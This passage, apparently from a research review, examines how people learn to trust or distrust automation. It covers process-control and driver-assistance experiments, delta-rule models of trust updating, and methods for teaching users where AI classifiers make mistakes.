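The early failure caused a sharp fall in trust ratings, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Checking did not decline as trust recovered. Throughout the two hours, students who had experienced a failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. Trust ratings at the end of a training course could therefore make it seem that a lesson has worn off when people are still acting on it.

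#### Looking without seeing

Five percentage points of extra checking can't account for much of the fall in errors. Of the 11 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, six had not opened every necessary reading, but the other five had.

The experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as each student decided and asked what the student had just seen. Four of those five could not report it correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it was much lower. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it.

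The first experiment in the same paper, with 56 students, had a similar result. Eighteen people followed a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had checked all the necessary readings. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. People who caught the error slowed down as soon as the readings didn't match the diagnosis.

Operators told to cross-check can therefore click through the checks without paying attention to them. For the same reason, counts of clicks, or of looks at a gauge, can overstate how well people are monitoring. Experiencing a real failure may help by showing people that a reading can disagree with the aid, which is hard to believe after a long series of checks in which the two agreed.

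### When training prepares people for a different failure

A later process-control experiment tested whether such lessons last and carry over from one kind of failure to another. The researchers trained 45 people for three and a half hours with automation that detected, diagnosed and repaired faults. One group used a fully reliable version, another used a version that gave wrong diagnoses, and the third used a version that missed faults. A week later, everyone returned for a three-hour test that included both kinds of failure.

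People who had trained on missed faults were very likely to be misled when the automation gave a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more operator errors than missed faults did. The groups had left training with different levels of trust, but those differences disappeared during the test.

Training on misses could leave people exposed to wrong diagnoses, because it showed them real failures but still gave them a false picture of the aid. During training, the automation sometimes missed a fault, but every diagnosis it gave was correct. People therefore had good reason to watch the system closely when there was no alarm, and equally good reason to believe any diagnosis that appeared.

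A sentence in the briefing could correct that picture, but three quarters of Bahner and colleagues' students accepted a wrong diagnosis even though they had heard that the aid could fail. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every main function. If an aid has too many functions for that, it seems better to use limited training time on wrong diagnoses than on missed faults, at least in tasks like these. An operator who follows a wrong diagnosis carries out the wrong repair and may stop looking for the real fault.

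#### Forty people who adapted

Another process-control study gives less reason to worry about what people experience in training. Forty participants trained for three hours with automation that was right either 100% or 50% of the time. They then worked for two and a half hours with a system that was 100% or 60% reliable. They could choose among six levels of automation, and most settled on one that did most of the work but left the decisions to them.

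Participants' experiences in training made little difference to their performance or complacency. The system's current reliability mattered more. Participants were complacent when the system was highly reliable, and they performed worse and lost confidence in themselves when it was not.

This result may differ from the Berlin results because of what people could learn during the test. When a system fails four times in ten, people notice within minutes that it is unreliable, whatever they learned beforehand. In Berlin, the aid worked perfectly until the failure used as the test, so people who had only been warned had no chance to learn from an earlier one. This doesn't explain everything, because people trained at 50% and tested at 100% might have been expected to stay cautious, as the Berlin students did. But the study had only about ten people for each combination of training and test, so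 it could easily have missed such an effect.

### How people learn reliability from outcomes

Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) measured how beliefs about an aid change from one outcome to the next, whereas the process-control experiments measured what people did after one or two failures. In three experiments, students at the University of Western Australia classified ships on a map by a set of rules. An aid then recommended a classification, which they could accept or reject, and they learned whether they or the aid had been right. After each ship, they stated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct.

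The aid's reliability changed during most sessions, without warning to the students. In one condition it switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. In another it dropped from 90% to 30% for 40 ships and then recovered. The students' estimates followed the true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The latest outcome had a particularly large effect on their estimates.

A later analysis compared several models of learning on the judgements of 240 of these students. The simplest successful model was the delta rule, in which people correct their estimate by a fixed fraction of their surprise:

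new estimate = old estimate + a(outcome − old estimate).

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the learning rate a is between 0 and 1. Suppose a is 0.1 and an operator thinks the aid is right 90% of the time. One failure lowers the estimate to 0.90 + 0.1(0 − 0.90) = 0.81. A success after that raises it by 0.019, to 0.829, and it takes about six successes in a row to get back to 0.90.

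The rule treats successes and failures the same way, but failures change the estimate more because they are more surprising. When the estimate is r, a failure lowers it r/(1 − r) times as much as a success raises it, which is 2.3 times at 70%, four times at 80% and nine times at 90%. This may be enough to explain the two- to fourfold asymmetry that Yang and colleagues found in trust ratings, without assuming that people are especially prone to remember errors or hold machines to a higher standard.

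The same ratio limits how long an estimate can take to recover. Someone with a lower learning rate recovers more slowly but also loses less, so a person who starts at 90% never needs more than about nine successes. The Berlin students needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their trust. On this model, they must have started out thinking the aid was right more than 95% of the time. That is possible, since the aid had made no errors in training, although a trust rating isn't a probability.

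#### What happens to a warning

In this model, a warning that the aid can fail lowers the operator's starting estimate of how often the aid is right. If that estimate starts at 80% and the aid then gets 20 cases right in a row, the estimate rises to almost 98%, and the warning has little remaining effect. Drivers similarly seem to gradually forget limits they have been told about but never encounter.

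The Berlin errors don't fit this account very well, because people who had only been warned did no worse after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. The account also doesn't explain why checking stayed high after trust had recovered. A person can conclude from one bad experience that checking is worthwhile and keep doing it as a rule, even while believing that the aid is nearly always right.

The delta rule also assumes that people see the outcomes. The students classifying ships received feedback after every decision, but the engine monitors did not. If people count each unnoticed failure as a success, their estimate of the aid's reliability settles too high. An aid that is right 87.5% of the time will seem about 96% reliable to someone who notices only a third of its failures. Outside information may be the only way to correct that person's estimate.

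#### One running estimate for two conditions

A person who keeps a single estimate learns the average. In the parcels example, where the aid is right on 95% of normal parcels and 35% of the dense quarter, each parcel changes the inspector's estimate on average by

a(0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 − estimate) = a(0.80 − estimate),

which is zero only at 80%. However many parcels go by, the estimate stays about 45 points too high for the dense ones. With a at 0.1, single outcomes make the estimate wobble around 80%, typically by about nine points, but the wobble depends on the last few parcels and has nothing to do with the one on the table. After an error on a dense parcel the inspector becomes more doubtful, and three times in four the next parcel is a normal one.

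An inspector can avoid this by estimating the aid's accuracy separately for each kind of parcel. If both estimates start at 80%, the inspector has to see about 21 dense parcels before the estimate for them comes within five points of the truth. That takes about 84 parcels in all, and by then the aid will have made around 14 errors on the dense ones. The inspector also has to suspect that density matters. A briefing, like the reference card in the FAA training study, provides the categories before the first error and can include the accuracy figures.

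The ship experiments can't show whether people form such separate estimates unprompted. The aid's errors were unrelated to the ships' features, so people could use only a single running estimate.

#### A fast estimate and a slow one

A two-kernel version of the delta rule best fitted the 240 students. It assumes that people keep two running estimates with the same starting point, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. They normally use the slow one, but switch to the fast one when the two differ by more than some threshold, which is a sign that something has changed.

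The table uses invented values to show how this works. The slow estimate has a learning rate of 0.05, the fast one has a rate of 0.4, and the threshold is 25 points.

| Latest outcomes | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap in points | Estimate used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 90% | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| One failure | 86% | 54% | 32 | 54% |
| A failure, then a success | 86% | 72% | 14 | 86% |
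| Two failures in a row | 81% | 32% | 49 | 32% |

A single failure makes a person very doubtful, and one success restores most of their confidence. A second failure in a row deepens the doubt. A model with a single learning rate cannot reproduce both patterns in the students' judgements, whatever the rate. A low rate understates how strongly they reacted to the latest outcome, and a high rate makes the effect of longer stretches of good or bad performance fade too quickly.

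The two-kernel model had the most support in seven of the eight conditions and came second in the other, where one unusual participant had tipped the result. However, among the students whose answers clearly favoured one model, one of the two forms of the delta rule was best for between 26% and 61%, depending on the condition. Others seemed to keep their estimate until they were convinced it was wrong, then change it in one jump. In some conditions a large minority showed no sign of learning, especially when reliability fell only from 90% to 70% and later recovered. Very few weighed every past outcome equally, which would have been the right approach if the aid's reliability had never changed.

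A fast estimate is useful to an operator when a bad condition lasts. If a storm degrades a sensor for an hour, the first failure or two will put the operator on guard for the rest of the hour. The estimate is much less useful when risky and safe cases alternate, because one or two successes on safe cases will restore the operator's confidence before the next risky case arrives. And however fast operators learn, they will still be relying on an estimate from the old condition when the first failure in a new one occurs, unless somebody has told them that the condition is different.

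## Drivers told the limits of cruise control and automated driving

Most car buyers learn the limits of their driver assistance from the owner's manual, if they read it, and otherwise from experience. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a speed the driver chooses and slows the car to keep a set gap when a slower vehicle is in front. It works in most motorway driving, and engineers know which conditions make it fail. The sensor can lose the vehicle ahead on a sharp curve, and the system may not respond properly to a stationary vehicle. Heavy rain weakens the radar signal, so the car can stop detecting the vehicle in front and speed up towards it.

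ACC also brakes gently. In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2007) simulated a system based on a 2004 Mercedes-Benz that could use only a third of the car's braking power, or 0.28 g. Braking at that rate stops a car travelling at 100 km/h in about 140 metres, compared with about 46 metres at full power. Drivers who don't know this can leave the braking to the system for too long. Seppelt and Lee cite a 1995 study by Nilsson in which drivers failed to intervene as they approached a stopped queue because they believed ACC could handle it.

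### Three descriptions of the same system

Beggiato and Krems (2013) tested whether a written description could prepare drivers for such limits. They chose 51 drivers from 396 applicants and split them into three matched groups of 17. Each group read a different description of the same adaptive cruise control (ACC) system, then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway with it three times within six weeks. The results below come from Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*.

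| Description | Trust over the three drives | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, including the limits | Rose steadily | Present before drivers had met a limit |
| Idealised, leaving the limits out | Fell steadily | Only after drivers had met a limit |
| Incorrect, including problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose steadily | Faded for the invented problems by the second drive |

Beggiato measured caution with a visual task that drivers worked on throughout each drive. Drivers who expect trouble should pause the task, so their completion rate indicated how much attention they were keeping for the road. Correctly informed drivers worked more slowly on the task in situations that ACC might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description did so only on later drives, in the kinds of situation that had already surprised them.

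This is better evidence that people use information about failure conditions selectively than the results from the engine monitors or the FAA volunteers, because drivers who had merely become suspicious of ACC would have neglected the visual task throughout the drive. The measure is indirect, though, since someone who stops doing a visual task has more attention to give the road but may not use it to check what the ACC is doing.

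#### Why trust kept falling

After using the system, all three groups came to understand it much as the correctly informed drivers did. Drivers given the idealised description thus learned the system's limits, but their trust kept falling and did not recover. This suggests that trust depends on more than what people believe an aid can do, because the groups' ratings did not converge as their understanding did.

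Beggiato concludes that failures don't reduce trust if people know about them beforehand. One explanation is that an unexpected failure contradicts what the driver believes about the system, while an expected one confirms it. Another is that drivers who had read a description of a system without problems felt misled when they met the problems, and may have stopped trusting whoever wrote the description. A group given no description would help separate these explanations, because its members could be surprised but not misled.

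Beggiato also found that warning drivers about problems that never occurred lowered their trust only at first, and concluded that more information is better in the long run. That seems right for trust, but a long list of warnings must also give drivers an accurate idea of where to be careful, and the results are less encouraging on whether it does.

### Limits that drivers never meet

Drivers gradually stopped including the invented problems in their understanding of ACC. This made their understanding more accurate in the simulator, where the problems did not exist. On a real road, however, a driver cannot tell a false warning from a true one about a rare problem.

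Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, found that true warnings also tended to fade from drivers' understanding of the system if the drivers never experienced the limits described. Fifteen drivers who had never used ACC read the owner's manual and then drove a test car along the same route ten times over two months. Their trust and acceptance did not fade. Both rose quickly at first and levelled off after the fifth drive, when each person had driven about 185 km, or three and a half hours.

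Ten drives at that rate cover about 370 km. If a limit comes up at random once every 1,000 km on average, a driver has a 69% chance of not encountering it in that distance. The limits that fade are therefore mostly the rare ones, which drivers get no practice with. The delta rule would also predict this fading.

Beggiato proposes reminding drivers periodically, for example on the car's display. Drivers could come to dismiss a reminder that appears every month whatever the weather. Showing the reminder about rain when the wipers are running fast would probably work better, since the driver could act on it at once. Neither of Beggiato's experiments tested reminders.

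Drivers can learn some of a system's limits from enough of the right kind of experience. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS*, drivers completed four simulator sessions with adaptive cruise control. One group met only routine situations at the edge of what the system could handle, and the other also met rare ones. Both groups understood the system better as the sessions went on. Unlike ordinary driving, a simulator can present rare failures on demand.

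### Do drivers who know the limits react sooner?

*The impact of drivers mental models of advanced vehicle technologies*, also from the AAA Foundation, compared drivers who understood adaptive cruise control (ACC) well with drivers who understood it poorly. The groups scored 93% and 66% on a knowledge test. They then drove in a simulator past hazards that the ACC might not be able to handle, such as a slow car and a slow motorcycle. According to the summary in *Understanding Adaptive Cruise Control*, drivers who understood ACC better responded earlier when it failed to detect an object ahead.

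The researchers grouped drivers by how much they understood, so the groups may also have differed in other ways, with the more knowledgeable drivers being more experienced or more careful. Beggiato and Krems avoided this problem by matching their groups and assigning what each would read, but they measured attention rather than how quickly drivers responded to a failure.

Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, studied 26 drivers, comparing regular users of ACC with people who had never used it. The users' understanding of the system affected how they reacted when it failed. The study found no effect of their trust in it, but a sample this small could easily have missed a modest one. The result is still a reason to test what drivers know after a briefing, and not just ask how much they trust the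 car.

Drivers who regularly use adaptive cruise control (ACC) may still not know its limits. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues note that users are unaware of some or all of these limits and that many trust the system too much. Some drivers can't even say whether they use ACC. Knowing the limits matters more as the systems do more. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* (2023) examines how drivers understand newer assistance systems and how much they trust them. Drivers using these systems are still responsible and have to be ready to take over quickly, but even a driver who can list every function may not know when to take over.

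### Showing drivers when the system nears its limits

A car can display its limits so that the driver doesn't have to remember them. Seppelt and Lee gave some drivers a screen that continuously showed how close the vehicle ahead was and how fast the gap was closing. Lines on the screen marked where adaptive cruise control (ACC) would reach its braking limit. The image faded in rain and froze whenever the sensor lost the vehicle ahead.

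The 24 drivers each completed four 20-minute drives in a simulator, two of them with ACC available. In the traffic drive, the vehicle ahead sometimes braked too hard for the ACC to keep its distance. In the rain drive, the sensor cut out for up to about five seconds at a time. Drivers could switch ACC on and off as they liked.

| | With the display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in traffic | 0 | 5 |
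| Reaction time to failures in traffic | Faster, and much the same for mild and severe failures | Slower, and longer as failures grew more severe |
| Early switch-offs in traffic | 8 | 2 |
| Braking response to failures in rain | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Outside the failures, drivers in both groups had ACC switched on about two thirds of the time, so the display did not reduce overall use. In traffic, drivers with the display more often switched ACC off before the hardest braking began, and so relied on it more selectively.

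Seppelt and Lee report p = .025 for the collision result, but the evidence is weaker than that. An exact two-sided test on the five collisions gives p = .06, and even that assumes the collisions were independent, when one or two poor drivers could have caused all five. The reaction times and following distances are more convincing because they are based on many more events.

#### What the drivers learned from it

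Seppelt and Lee told both groups how hard the adaptive cruise control could brake. They pointed out the lines on the display but did not explain what the lines meant. Drivers could have worked out the meaning by watching what happened when the shape crossed a line. They could also have ignored the lines and used the display only to see sooner that the vehicle ahead was braking.

The manual drives partly support the simpler explanation. With no automation to monitor, drivers with the display still kept a more consistent distance from the vehicle ahead when they braked. They also answered questions in a listening task just as accurately and more quickly, by about 1.2 seconds in rain. The display evidently made following another car easier, whether or not people learned anything about ACC from it. A group that saw the same picture without the limit lines would have shown how much the limits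 contributed.

In rain, the drivers seem to have needed less help to recognise the danger. Many switched ACC off while the rain was still light, and they did so about equally often with and without the display. In an earlier experiment without the display, Seppelt, Lees and Lee found that people relied on ACC less in rain than in heavy traffic (*Driver Distraction and Reliance*). Drivers can see rain, and it makes them uneasy about driving in general. Because they used ACC so little in the rain, they met few failures there, so the display experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit.

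Drivers can also see one kind of failure coming more easily than the other. When the vehicle ahead brakes hard, its brake lights and the shrinking gap show that ACC is about to reach its limit. When rain keeps the sensor from detecting the vehicle ahead, that vehicle does nothing unusual, so the driver can tell from the rain that a failure is more likely but not when it will happen. Seppelt and Lee also thought the fading image was a poor cue, partly because it hid the freezing that would have revealed each failure.

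Drivers who knew the condition still took time to adjust to it. In each spell of rain or traffic, failures became more severe until the middle and then symmetrically milder. Drivers used ACC less in the second half than in the first, though it was equally reliable in both. Their reliance lagged behind the system's reliability, as with the students who classified ships.

Seppelt and Lee suggest that experiments disagree about whether adaptive cruise control makes driving safer partly because researchers have exposed drivers to failures without the conditions that would cause them on the road. They cite Bagheri and Jamieson on this point.

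### Explaining a takeover afterwards

More advanced systems steer as well as control speed, and let the driver do something else for part of the journey. When the car reaches a situation it can't handle, it issues a takeover request, and the driver has to resume control. Körber, Prasch and Bengler (2018), in *Why Do I Have to Drive Now?*, tested whether people trust such a car more if it explains the request afterwards. Forty people each had to take over three times in a driving simulator, for reasons that ranged from obvious to obscure. Half of them received an explanation after each takeover.

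The explanations did not raise trust. Drivers who received none trusted the system as much after each takeover as before it, so there was no lost trust to restore. Those who received explanations trusted it less after a takeover caused by roadworks. Drivers with and without explanations rated the system as equally acceptable, before and after the drive.

The explanations changed drivers' ratings of how well they understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers. These ratings don't measure actual understanding. The abstract reports no effect on how the drivers behaved.

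This looks very different from the target-detection studies, where giving a reason for the aid's errors raised trust. One difference is that a takeover request is hardly an error. The car has detected its limit and handed over control, which a driver may see as the system working properly. The fall in trust after the roadworks could even be sensible, because a driver who learns that the system cannot handle roadworks has good reason to trust it less at the next ones. To check this, researchers would have to ask separately about trust at roadworks and trust elsewhere.

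### Naming the cause of a malfunction in advance

In the second experiment of *The More You Know*, Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2020) told some of the 47 participants before a simulated motorway drive that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors and cause a malfunction. They told the others only that the car would stop safely if it malfunctioned. Midway through the drive, about half of each group experienced a malfunction in which the car signalled a problem, slowed down and stopped at the side of the motorway.

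| Average trust (1 to 7) | Before the malfunction | Just after | Next rating | End of drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the cause, malfunction | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |
| Did not know the cause, malfunction | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Knew the cause, no malfunction | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 | 5.98 |
| Did not know the cause, no malfunction | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 | 6.22 |

Trust dipped significantly after the malfunction among drivers who did not know the cause, but not among those who did. Ratings fell less among informed drivers who had the malfunction than among informed drivers who had none. Kraus and colleagues think the longer questionnaire at that point may have made people more critical.

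They did not test whether the two dips differed from each other, which the claim about information requires. In a rough check using their published averages and test statistics, the difference between the dips is not significant (p is about .13, with 12 informed and 11 uninformed drivers). The experiment is consistent with a protective effect of information but does not establish one.

#### The practice malfunction

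The informed drivers had also experienced a malfunction during practice, including the safe stop, while the uninformed drivers had not. The informed drivers' trust might therefore have held up because they had already seen the car stop safely, whether or not they knew about glare.

In the first experiment in the same paper, experiencing a malfunction beforehand evidently wasn't enough to prevent a drop in trust. All 31 participants had a malfunction during practice but weren't told why. When another occurred during the main drive, average trust still fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then recovered to 5.74. The two experiments differed in several ways, including takeover requests in the first but not the second, so this comparison can only suggest that the explanation in the second contributed.

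Telling drivers about the limits did not noticeably lower their trust. Before the main drive, informed drivers' trust averaged 5.19 and uninformed drivers' averaged 5.33, not a significant difference. The information had no lasting benefit for trust either, since uninformed drivers had regained theirs by the end. Beggiato's drivers who were given the idealised description never regained their trust, but they met the undisclosed limits repeatedly over several weeks, whereas Kraus and colleagues' drivers had a single malfunction followed by faultless driving.

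Informed drivers said they had expected a malfunction more than uninformed drivers did (3.82 against 2.39 on the seven-point scale, p = .006). This shows that they remembered the warning, but not that they could recognise when glare was likely, which is the useful part of knowing the cause.

Kraus and colleagues did not measure any behaviour that could reveal reliance, which they list as a limitation. Drivers also did not have to detect the malfunction themselves, because the car announced the problem and dealt with it.

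### When the car gives no warning

A silent failure is one that the automation does not announce, so the driver has to notice it from the way the car behaves. De Winter, Stanton and colleagues found in a simulator that people using automation reacted quickly to obvious events such as a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car, but often did not react when the automation itself failed while the car was moving slowly. At low speed, such a failure makes little visible difference to how the car behaves.

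Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, compared failures with and without a warning. They analysed data from 50 drivers, aged 19 to 39, who each completed four runs of about five minutes in light or heavy traffic. Partway through each run, the automated car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. When that vehicle slowed, a message to brake appeared in only two of the four runs.

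| Average rating (1 to 7) | Warning | No warning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 4.96 | 3.89 | 1.07 |
| Heavy traffic | 4.35 | 3.89 | 0.46 |

Correa-Jullian and colleagues call this rating perceived trust, but it averages three answers about whether the driver could understand the system, agreed with its decisions and found it trustworthy. A warning could have raised the average by making the car easier to understand without making anyone trust it more. Reporting the three answers separately would show whether this happened.

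Drivers learned from the warning when to brake, but not why the car was tailgating or when it might do so again, so the results concern alerts more than knowledge of limits. The practice runs may also have wrongly taught drivers that no warning meant no danger. In those runs, they watched the car keep a safe distance and then responded to a warning when the gap became too small. The published procedure doesn't mention telling them that the warning might not come. If they weren't told, they had reason to trust its absence, much as trainees who had seen only missed faults had reason to believe every diagnosis. It would be easy to extend the experiment by telling half of the drivers that the car might fail without warning.

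Drivers' trust in automated driving as a whole fell over the session, with the share who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle dropping from 74% to 28%. They had just seen the car tailgate four times in about 20 minutes, so some loss of trust was justified. They also became less willing to let the car drive when they were tired or bored, or in bad weather, although the experiment had tested none of those conditions. That reluctance is hard to call an error, because a car that can't keep its distance on an ordinary drive probably won't do better in fog.

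Correa-Jullian and colleagues also recorded how the cars moved, how quickly drivers reacted and whether they crashed, but left the analysis of those data for later work. The most important questions are whether drivers who had already experienced one silent failure braked sooner at the next, and whether they did so only when the gap was closing or kept taking control when the car was driving normally.

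## Users told where an AI model makes mistakes

Engineers can list the limits of adaptive cruise control before anyone drives the car, because those limits follow from parts they chose, such as a radar that works less well in rain. A model that learns from examples has weaknesses that its developers didn't choose and can discover only from its mistakes, such as an image classifier's tendency to confuse two kinds of woodpecker. To tell users when such a model fails, someone first has to collect its errors, work out what they have in common and describe the pattern.

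*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) explains that fixing a model's weaknesses is often impractical. The extra training data can be expensive or hard to find, and developers report that repairing one weakness can make a model start failing in unrelated ways. Describing a weakness to users lets them work with the model in the meantime.

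### Which error patterns people can learn

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the line between a model's successes and its failures the error boundary. If a model h gives the answer h(x) to an input x, its error boundary is the function

f(x, h(x)) = true if h(x) is correct, and false if it is not.

This differs from the model's decision boundary, which separates inputs that get one answer from inputs that get another. A model that sorts patients into high and low risk has its decision boundary between those two groups, but its errors might all involve older patients with high blood pressure. A user's idea of when to trust the model is a guess at f.

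Bansal and colleagues expected people to guess better when the boundary was simple, meaning that a few features describe it, and consistent, meaning that the model rarely breaks the pattern. They tested this with a game in which objects pass along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin labels each one as defective or not. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting pays on average when

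4p − 16(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.8.

Players could not judge the objects themselves, so their score depended entirely on learning when Marvin was wrong. For one player, it was wrong about small circles, which the player could have learned at the start from a six-word sentence. Instead, the player first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then separately on small blue ones, and then lost money on a red one again before working out that colour made no difference. Most of the player's mistakes came in the first 45 rounds.

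Players scored higher when one combination of features, such as red and square, marked Marvin's errors than when two did. Scores generally fell as the objects had more features. Players' choices improved steadily as long as Marvin was always right outside the failure condition, even if it was wrong on only 70% or 85% of the objects within it. When Marvin was also wrong on 15% of the other objects, the share of players choosing correctly stayed near 50%.

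In both cases, the best policy was to overrule Marvin within the condition and accept its answer elsewhere. But when Marvin also made errors outside the condition, accepting its answer there earned only 1 cent on average, compared with 4 when it didn't, so players had less reason to learn the pattern and more trouble seeing it. The success rates are also somewhat inflated. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people per experimental condition and dropped those with scores in the bottom quarter as likely spam, which would also remove people who tried to learn the boundary and failed.

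Nobody told these players where Marvin failed, but an error boundary that is easy to learn from experience should also be easier to explain in a briefing. Developers can therefore help users by choosing a model whose errors follow a simple pattern. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argue in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that predictable performance may be worth a slight loss of accuracy.

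### When an update changes the pattern

What users learn about a model's mistakes applies to one version of the model. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues point out that an update can make a model more accurate and still hurt the team, because the new version's errors conflict with users' experience of the old one. They measure an update's compatibility by the share of inputs the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Their experiments, summarised in *Beyond Accuracy*, showed that a more accurate but incompatible update could lower the team's performance.

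The parcel inspector who followed the aid only on normal parcels could run into this problem. Suppose an update lowers the aid's accuracy on normal parcels from 95% to 90% but raises it on dense ones from 35% to 95%, so that its overall accuracy rises from 80% to 91%. An inspector who keeps to the old rule now gets 270 normal parcels and 75 dense ones right, or 86% of the total, down from 90% before the update. An inspector who hears about the change and follows the aid on every parcel gets 91% right.

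Bansal and colleagues recommend penalising a new model during training for errors on inputs where users have learned to trust the old one. In the parcels example, this would protect the inspector's accuracy on normal parcels. It would not help with the dense ones, where the aid is now better than the inspector, who will keep ignoring it unless someone tells him or her that it has improved.

### Lessons that users write for themselves

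If a model's error pattern is unknown, one option is to show users well-chosen examples and let them work it out. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried this with 150 crowdworkers, who could answer each question about a Wikipedia passage themselves or hand it to an AI.

Mozannar and colleagues simulated the AI because they had analysed the errors of a leading real model and found only a few small regions where it failed, which would have made it hard to check what people learned. They divided the passages into 11 topics, such as soccer and politics, and made the AI always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Few real models have such a clear boundary between what they get right and what they get wrong.

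One group of 50 people worked through nine lessons, each on a different topic. In each one, they answered a question, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and saw two contrasting examples and a list of words typical of the topic. Then they wrote a rule in their own words about when to rely on the AI. Their rules stayed on screen during the test, which had 15 questions. The AI could answer seven of them correctly.

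People who had lessons scored an average of 58.2 out of 100, based on how closely the words of each answer matched the correct one. A group without lessons scored 57.6, but its members had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, which the people with lessons could not do. The lessons produced no overall gain over seeing the answer.

Mozannar and colleagues then read the rules and found that only 25 of the 50 people had written the right ones. Those 25 scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest. Some of the others wrote rules that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good at questions about musicians. The difference suggests that knowing the pattern helps, but people who read carefully would probably both write better rules and answer more questions correctly.

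The people who wrote the right rules also made surprisingly little use of them. They scored 53.4 on the questions they handed to the AI, compared with the 46.7 they would have scored by handing over every question. If they had applied the rules consistently, they would have handed over only questions on topics where the AI was always right, and scored close to 100 on those. They evidently found it much harder to apply a rule to a new passage than to write one.

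### Finding error regions and putting them into words

Half of the learners had drawn the wrong lesson, so the next step was to give learners the descriptions. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that automatically finds the regions, describes them and turns them into lessons. In the main test, people used a real object-detection model to help them decide whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light.

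The method needs data about people as well as about the model. Twenty-five participants judged photographs without the model and then with its help, and the researchers recorded when participants chose to use its answer. The researchers could then estimate where the person or the model did better, and where people already made the right choice between the two. Teaching people to distrust the model is of little use on photographs where they already ignore it.

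Next, a program called CLIP converts each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for photographs with similar content. A region consists of a centre c, a radius γ and a set of weights w that determine how much each number counts. A photograph with embedding e belongs to the region if

‖w ∘ (e − c)‖ < γ,

where ∘ means multiplying the lists entry by entry and ‖ ‖ is the length of the result. (The full method also includes the model's answer in e.) Each region comes with one recommendation, either to use the model's answer or to ignore it.

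The method searches for the region where following the recommendation would prevent the most errors compared with what people already do. It penalises regions that are too small, too large or too mixed. In one set of tests, a region had to contain between 1% and 20% of the examples, and the same recommendation had to be right for at least 80% of them. It then repeats the search to find more regions, up to ten in the traffic-light study.

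A large language model writes the descriptions. It receives captions for 15 examples from inside the region and five from outside, and drafts a phrase that distinguishes the two groups. The program then finds the outside example that best fits the phrase and the inside example that fits it worst, adds both to the list and prompts the model for a new draft. In one case the region contained empty highways at night. The first draft mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the lack of traffic, because captions mention only cars that are present. After the program added a busy city street as a counterexample, the description included the lack of congestion on the highway.

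In the lessons, users try an example from each region and learn whether they and the model were right. They then see the region's description, the recommendation, how well people and the model do there, and a gallery of further examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

A fluent description can still miss the real pattern. To check for this, Mozannar and colleagues planted known regions in several datasets and compared them with the regions their method found. The method scored 0.02 on the road photographs and 0.17 on its best dataset, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rival methods scored no higher than 0.11 on any dataset. These results suggest that finding where a learned model fails is still hard, even before anyone tries to explain the failures to users.

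#### A gain on traffic lights but none on exam questions

Four groups of 50 people took part in the traffic-light study, some of them under two conditions. They judged 20 photographs in each condition.

| Traffic-light task | Accuracy | Pressed "use AI" | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | – | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% | – | 5.4 |
| Person with model, no lessons | 77.2% | 16.5% | 7.8 |
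| Lessons with descriptions | 82.6% | 25.5% | 5.9 |
| Lessons without descriptions, using a rival method's regions | 80.4% | 24.4% | 6.8 |
| Recommendations on screen, no lessons | 81.4% | 21.4% | 8.7 |
| Lessons with descriptions, and recommendations on screen | 79.9% | 66.5% | 7.6 |

The lessons with descriptions raised accuracy by 5.4 points over no lessons (p = .042 after correction for several tests), and people also decided faster. The other conditions did not differ significantly from having no lessons. Lessons with and without descriptions differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the study can't show that the descriptions or the better regions caused the gain. Mozannar and colleagues nonetheless took the weaker result for lessons without descriptions as a sign that the gain came from more than practice.

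Everyone, including the people without lessons, had seen a card listing the model's accuracy overall and on several kinds of photograph. The comparison group therefore already had some information about when the model fails, but not all of it was usable, because users can only apply a failure condition they can recognise without knowing the answer. For example, the card listed the model's accuracy as 62% on photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% on those with none. Users can't apply these figures directly, because they are trying to decide whether there is a traffic light.

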